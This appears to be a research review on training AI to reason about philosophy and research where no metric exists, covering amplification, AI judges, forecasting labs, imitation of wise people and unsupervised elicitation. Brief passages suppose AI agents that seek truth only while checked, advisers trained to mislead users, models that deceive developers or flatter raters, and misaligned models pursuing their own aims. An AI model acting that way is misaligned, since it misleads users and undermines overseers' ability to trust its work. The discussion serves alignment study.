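Both sides of that exchange assumed that there is a correct answer that one could miss. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts that there always is one. He uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith sees philosophy largely as a way to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People look for principles that fit their intuitions about ordinary cases, apply those principles to new cases, and revise either the principles or the intuitions when the two conflict. One example is the question of whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to extend existing morality to this case, but people could still care that an AI extends it their way.

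If this is right, human judgement is part of what makes an answer good, and a model that goes against everything people would endorse has not discovered something they missed. The argument for training on experts then becomes much stronger. But quick ratings are still only a proxy for what people would endorse on reflection. The raters changed many of their ratings after a few hours of discussion. Different people might also reach different conclusions however long they reflected, which is close to Wei Dai's point. Carlsmith accepts this and says a developer has to choose whose reflection to follow.

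He also argues that AI often does not need to get philosophy exactly right. Many questions have low stakes, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. People constantly make mistakes about more serious ones, such as whether a remark was dishonest, and still get by. An AI with a slightly different idea of honesty could still behave honestly in every case that matters. It can also often ask when it is unsure.

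Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy by default. He is mainly concerned with whether it will actually reason that way. He would train models on excellent examples, especially of people applying a principle to a real decision, which he thinks are more useful than academic papers. He would also have the best available people evaluate the models' reasoning. Unlike forecasters, these evaluators can't test themselves on similar questions whose answers arrive sooner, because philosophy never provides that kind of feedback.

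Some people object to making AI better at conceptual reasoning at all. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) expects the effort to fail at its own goal, and thinks weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI safe, because it stops models that are already somewhat misaligned from pursuing their own aims coherently. Supporters expect the effort to help safety research more than it helps AI to scheme. A benchmark of rated critiques can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a model would do with the skill.

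Carlsmith's main example of a question that AI does need to get right is where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. People have only a rough idea of the answer, and AI that can predict their reactions very accurately will face cases unlike any that people have met. Some of these cases may be too complicated to explain to a person, and others may leave no time to ask. In others, the AI may predict that people will approve of its plan under one description and reject it under another. It can't settle the question by asking them, because it would first have to choose a description, and that choice could itself be manipulative.

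## Proposals for passing the experts without a metric

A model trained on philosophers' ratings learns which arguments those philosophers approve of. To train it to reason better than they do, a developer needs some other signal. Researchers have proposed giving AI assistants to the experts, letting each generation of AI judge the next, trusting methods that work on questions with known answers, and drawing on what a model has already learned from human writing. Most of the evidence for these ideas comes from tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

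### An expert with copies of the model

In *iterated amplification*, a model learns to imitate an expert who has help from copies of the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too large for one person to do or judge well. One example is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Learning from how such systems turned out would mean waiting about ten years for each result.

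One round might go like this:

1. The expert splits the question into three parts: which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each.
2. Three copies of the model answer. They report that design A would carry 20,000 more passengers a day, that it would cost $400 million more, and that its tunnel might open late.
3. The expert decides that the extra passengers are worth the cost and the risk, and answers "A".
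4. Training makes the model more likely to answer "A" when it sees the original question alone.

The last step is ordinary imitation learning, except that the model imitates an expert with assistants. The expert then starts the next round with a slightly better model.

At first the model answers at random, so the expert has to work alone, and the model learns only the expert's simplest answers. The expert can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns these new answers next. If every question splits into three, an answer draws on three simpler answers after one round, nine after two and 243 after five. Christiano and colleagues hope the final model will approximate an exponentially large team of copies of the expert.

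AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by imitating its own search, but game results kept it from reinforcing its own mistakes. Iterated amplification has no such check, and its only standard for a good answer is the expert's way of splitting questions and combining the answers to the parts.

The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. The coordination doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

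Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items many times. To find its position after 16 shuffles, one can ask where it is after eight, and then where an item in that position would be after eight more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

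A short program split the questions, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiments don't show whether people could split real questions well. Mistakes could also build up. Suppose an answer is right only if all three of its parts are right, and the simplest answers are right 95% of the time. Accuracy then falls to 86% after one level of splitting, 63% after two and 25% after three. The puzzles largely avoid this because their steps are simple and exact. A question about free will may not split into easier parts, and an expert who combines the parts badly will teach the model the same mistake in every round.

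### A ladder of AI judges

In iterated amplification, a person stays in charge of what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving that job to AI after the first round. The blogger wrote the essay while visiting Forethought, a research organisation.

In this "escalating ladder", philosophers first grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers train the systems to get higher grades. This should produce some systems that are better at philosophy than most philosophers. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it. The judges should reward skill whether or not they agree with the conclusion, although a conclusion like "the Earth is flat" would count against the reasoning. Developers could also train several AI judges separately and trust the conclusions they converge on.

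The ladder works only if every judge can recognise philosophy that is better than its own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can do this, because recognising that Derek Parfit, an influential moral philosopher, did very good philosophy is easier than doing philosophy at that level. However, most of Parfit's admirers read his work after other philosophers had tested and praised it. A judge on the ladder would have to assess an unfamiliar argument without that help.

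It is also unclear how each new judge would learn to notice more faults than the one before it. A lawyer's ratings of a model's drafts stop helping once the drafts differ mainly in ways the lawyer can't judge. A new AI judge would have to notice faults that the previous judge missed, although its training never rewarded it for doing so. It could still gain that ability by other means, such as being a larger model, but it would not gain it from the ladder of judges.

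Bentham's Bulldog raises a different doubt, that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally skilled, in which case greater skill would lead to several conclusions instead of one. Overall, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and expects AI to get closer than people even if it doesn't find them.

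TASTE, a test Anthropic published in August 2026, gives some evidence on whether AI is ready to take over the judging. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with them 77% of the time.

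The comparison is uneven because the researchers had discussed and revised their scores, and the models had no such discussion. Before that discussion, researchers' preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time. A test that rewards agreement with the researchers also couldn't identify a model that judged proposals better than they did. Still, an AI judge that can't yet match people's judgement of research is a poor candidate for the second rung of the ladder.

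### Reasoning methods with a good record

Another plan in the same essay comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. It uses success metrics to choose a way of reasoning, then applies that way of reasoning where there is no metric:

1. Developers train several extremely capable AI systems to reason by different rules. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another trusts general principles. They might also differ in how they weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data.
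2. Developers test the systems on questions with answers, in fields like mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put philosophical questions to the systems that did best, and possibly combine the answers.

Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but notes that good reasoning may differ between the two kinds of question. Success in science might mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics might require starting from the right intuitions.

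A record on checkable questions also can't help developers choose between rules that matter only in philosophy, so the plan seems better at ruling out bad reasoners than at settling disputes between good ones. Suppose two systems are equally good at forecasting elections and proving theorems, but one treats people's reactions to the trolley problem as strong evidence about morality and the other ignores them. They could reach opposite conclusions about utilitarianism, and their records would give developers no reason to trust one over the other.

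#### Forecasting as a laboratory

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) applies a similar idea to a smaller gap, between forecasts that resolve within a year and those that take longer.

AI systems could write, answer and score enough questions about tomorrow's news for a model to learn directly from the results. Finnveden expects questions that take one to twelve months to resolve to produce too few results for this, but enough to compare strategies. For longer forecasts, people would have to rate the model's reasoning, and they would use the one-to-twelve-month questions as a "lab" for learning how to rate it.

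For example, developers could have some systems reason from historical analogies and others from current trends, then compare their Brier scores on several hundred questions. If analogies did badly, people rating forecasts about 2050 could be more sceptical of arguments from analogy. Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons, so that the lessons generalise sensibly to longer forecasts. A 100,000-word prompt that improves forecasts for reasons nobody understands would be much less useful.

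The laboratory could also test whether people are easy to mislead. One team would train AI advisers to give subtly bad advice about medium-range questions, and researchers would check whether users noticed. If they didn't, Finnveden says, we should assume that a deceptive AI could mislead us about the long-range questions too.

Finnveden's most ambitious suggestion is to train a capable model without data from the last three, 30 or even 300 years. Researchers could then ask it long-range questions whose answers they already know. This would be a way to build the AI that Silver and Sutton imagined, trained on the ideas of 300 years ago. But little text survives from that time, so modern models would have to write most of the training data without revealing later events. Even recent data is hard to date reliably, because websites update old articles.

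AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months, so researchers could start much of this work today. The work applies most directly to questions whose answers come late, and less directly to moral questions, which may never have an answer to compare with a forecast.

#### Rewarding the search for truth

Josh Clymer, in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, would reward AI agents for how they improve their beliefs. The post responds to the worry that people who can't do some kind of research will only teach an AI to repeat their own bad ideas. Clymer suggests the following training:

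1. Agents answer research questions, and people grade them on matters such as how they respond to evidence and whether they identify important uncertainties.
2. Developers choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.
3. They train several agents under slightly different conditions, to reduce the effect of any one grader's bias.
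4. When developers face an important question, the agents do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, then give a combined answer.

Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone but don't place it on the target. The graders need to recognise a step towards the truth without knowing where it will lead. Developers could test the agents by hiding everything published after 2020 from them, then checking whether they forecast better than people and rediscover the main results in major fields of research.

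Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are only trying to win approval. Such agents would seek the truth while people could check their work but might stop once people no longer could. The plan therefore assumes that agents start out making about as honest an effort as human researchers do, and that they can keep one another honest as the work gets harder.

Commenters on the post doubted both assumptions. One said the plan would require an agent that couldn't tell original research from work that people know how to grade, and that hiding enough information to ensure this could make the agent useless for many kinds of research. Another argued that agents with unclear or shifting goals might push one another in any direction. Clymer replied that groups of people with conflicting goals often make progress anyway, and that agents could be better behaved than people. The reply is a reason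 to think the plan could work, but it doesn't give developers a way to check whether it did.

### How much research skill depends on a score

Clymer's plan requires research skills to carry over from work people can score to work they can't. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured some of these skills on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming ability didn't decide the outcome.

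Twenty-four people with relevant research experience, many from leading AI companies and universities, did the same job with the same coding agent. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

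Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Because there were only about three experts per task, the best expert attempt may fall well short of what the world's best researchers could do.

The models improved mainly by choosing and combining known methods well. A model with access to the web examined 540 of their final submissions and found no important component that was new to the literature, either in those or in the experts' submissions. Even strong models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

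All the tasks had scores, and in the main experiment the models received each attempt's validation score. The results therefore show better judgement where there is a metric, but they don't show that this judgement transfers to unscored work.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing that. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from two models on four of the tasks. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, so it is also unclear how they would have compared with the models under the same conditions. Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. This was sensible, but it was possible only because the tasks had results that a test could measure.

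Deciding which problems are worth studying is even harder to score, and TasteVal did not include it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Imitating wise people

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, recommends training a separate model to imitate each of several wise people, without asking anyone to score an AI's wisdom and with as little reinforcement learning as possible. Users would then consult a group of these models, which could debate one another.

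Leong's main argument is that imitation is a safer target than wisdom. Suppose training accidentally teaches a model to deceive its developers. If its task is to predict what a certain philosopher would say, it may mislead them about the philosopher's answer, but if its task is to be wise, it may mislead them about what is true, which is more likely to do harm.

Imitation is also easier to check than wisdom. Developers can ask the philosopher, or keep some of the philosopher's writing out of the training data and see whether the model predicts it. They might have to follow advice for years to find out that it was unwise. Leong adds that people would be less likely to trust the models too much, because the models would often disagree.

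Leong thinks that asking people to rate an AI's advice directly is a more powerful way to train it, but it could reward the AI for flattering its raters. It could also blend views that only make sense separately. One person might give good advice about becoming rich and another about spiritual life, but a mixture of their advice might help with neither.

A developer can measure how closely a model resembles a philosopher, but still has to decide which philosophers are wise. Leong accepts that this choice is subjective and argues that choosing raters is just as subjective, though less obviously so. An accurate copy would also repeat the philosopher's mistakes. The models would do better than the people they imitate only if debate, amplification or some other method improved their answers, which is unproven. Leong describes the essay's assessments as "hot-takes".

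### Drawing out what a model already knows

A language model may have learned more than its output shows when it imitates people. If so, experts might only have to indicate which concept it should use, without labelling every example correctly.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this on a small scale. A weak model stood in for human experts and labelled examples, which were then used to train a stronger model. The stronger model was usually more accurate than the weak one. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5's performance when the training method also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers.

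This can work if the correct answers follow a pattern the strong model has already learned, and the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn. But with too much training, the model learns the mistakes too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reached a similar conclusion mathematically, and found that the quality of the weak teacher is one of the main limits. A language model may also copy people's mistakes more easily than those of a small model, because it was trained on so much human writing.

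#### Labels without any teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together, using only a model that has learned to predict text. It tries to maximise this score:

α × Σ log p(label | the example and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second part stops the method from giving every example the same label.

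One of their examples has four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

| Claims labelled true | Contradictions | How well the labels fit together |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Yes | Ruled out |
| 2 and 3 | None | Badly, because no single idea explains both |
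| 1 and 3 | None | Less well, because they conflict with the model's idea of harmlessness |
| 2 and 4 | None | Well |

The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then adds or changes one label at a time, resolves any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score rises. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on people's labels | Trained on its own labels |
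|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

The blog task is the clearest evidence of a model surpassing people without labels from them. Five people who tried it were right about 60% of the time, and the model about 80%. But the five were not experts at the task, and the researchers needed the bloggers' self-reported gender to measure the difference.

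The chatbot result means something different because the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. The model's own labels may have helped it predict the majority by avoiding individual raters' inconsistency, so the result doesn't show that it judged better than people do.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on such labels. On average, the chatbot scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another reward model gave the scores, so this comparison had no independent metric either.

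The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. The task was designed to be impossible, but a new standard of good philosophy could be similarly hard to find if few people had ever used it.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for the successes. When many rules could explain a few known answers, a simple one is usually the safer choice. The paper measures simplicity by the probability that the model, trained on an enormous amount of text, assigns to a whole set of answers. Labels that fit together therefore tend to generalise well. But a widespread human misconception can also fit together well, and this argument does not guarantee that a model will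 reject it.

#### When something stands out more than truth

Newer tests are less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of getting a model to separate true statements from false ones. Some used no labels, including a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute. Others used labels only for easy questions, a small version of Shulman's idea of relying on what works where answers are known.

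In one test, the model chose between two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a remark that someone agreed with one solution, which was picked at random. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. In another test, the model judged whether political statements were factually correct. All but one type of method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

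Training on easy questions sometimes helped with very different tasks. The researchers trained one method only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious computer commands. With a large model, it scored 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the available examples were safe, no other method without correct labels for the task scored above 0.75. But with a smaller model, the method trained on numbers scored only 0.67, and no method was reliable across all the tests.

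Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what people or governments ought to do. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the political claims. All the methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, even those that did well on the mathematics. Combining several methods only partly fixed this.

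These experiments used older, fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better. The researchers could measure the failures because they knew which answers were correct and which questions had no agreed answer. They warn that on questions people can't check, such a method could keep failing without anyone noticing.
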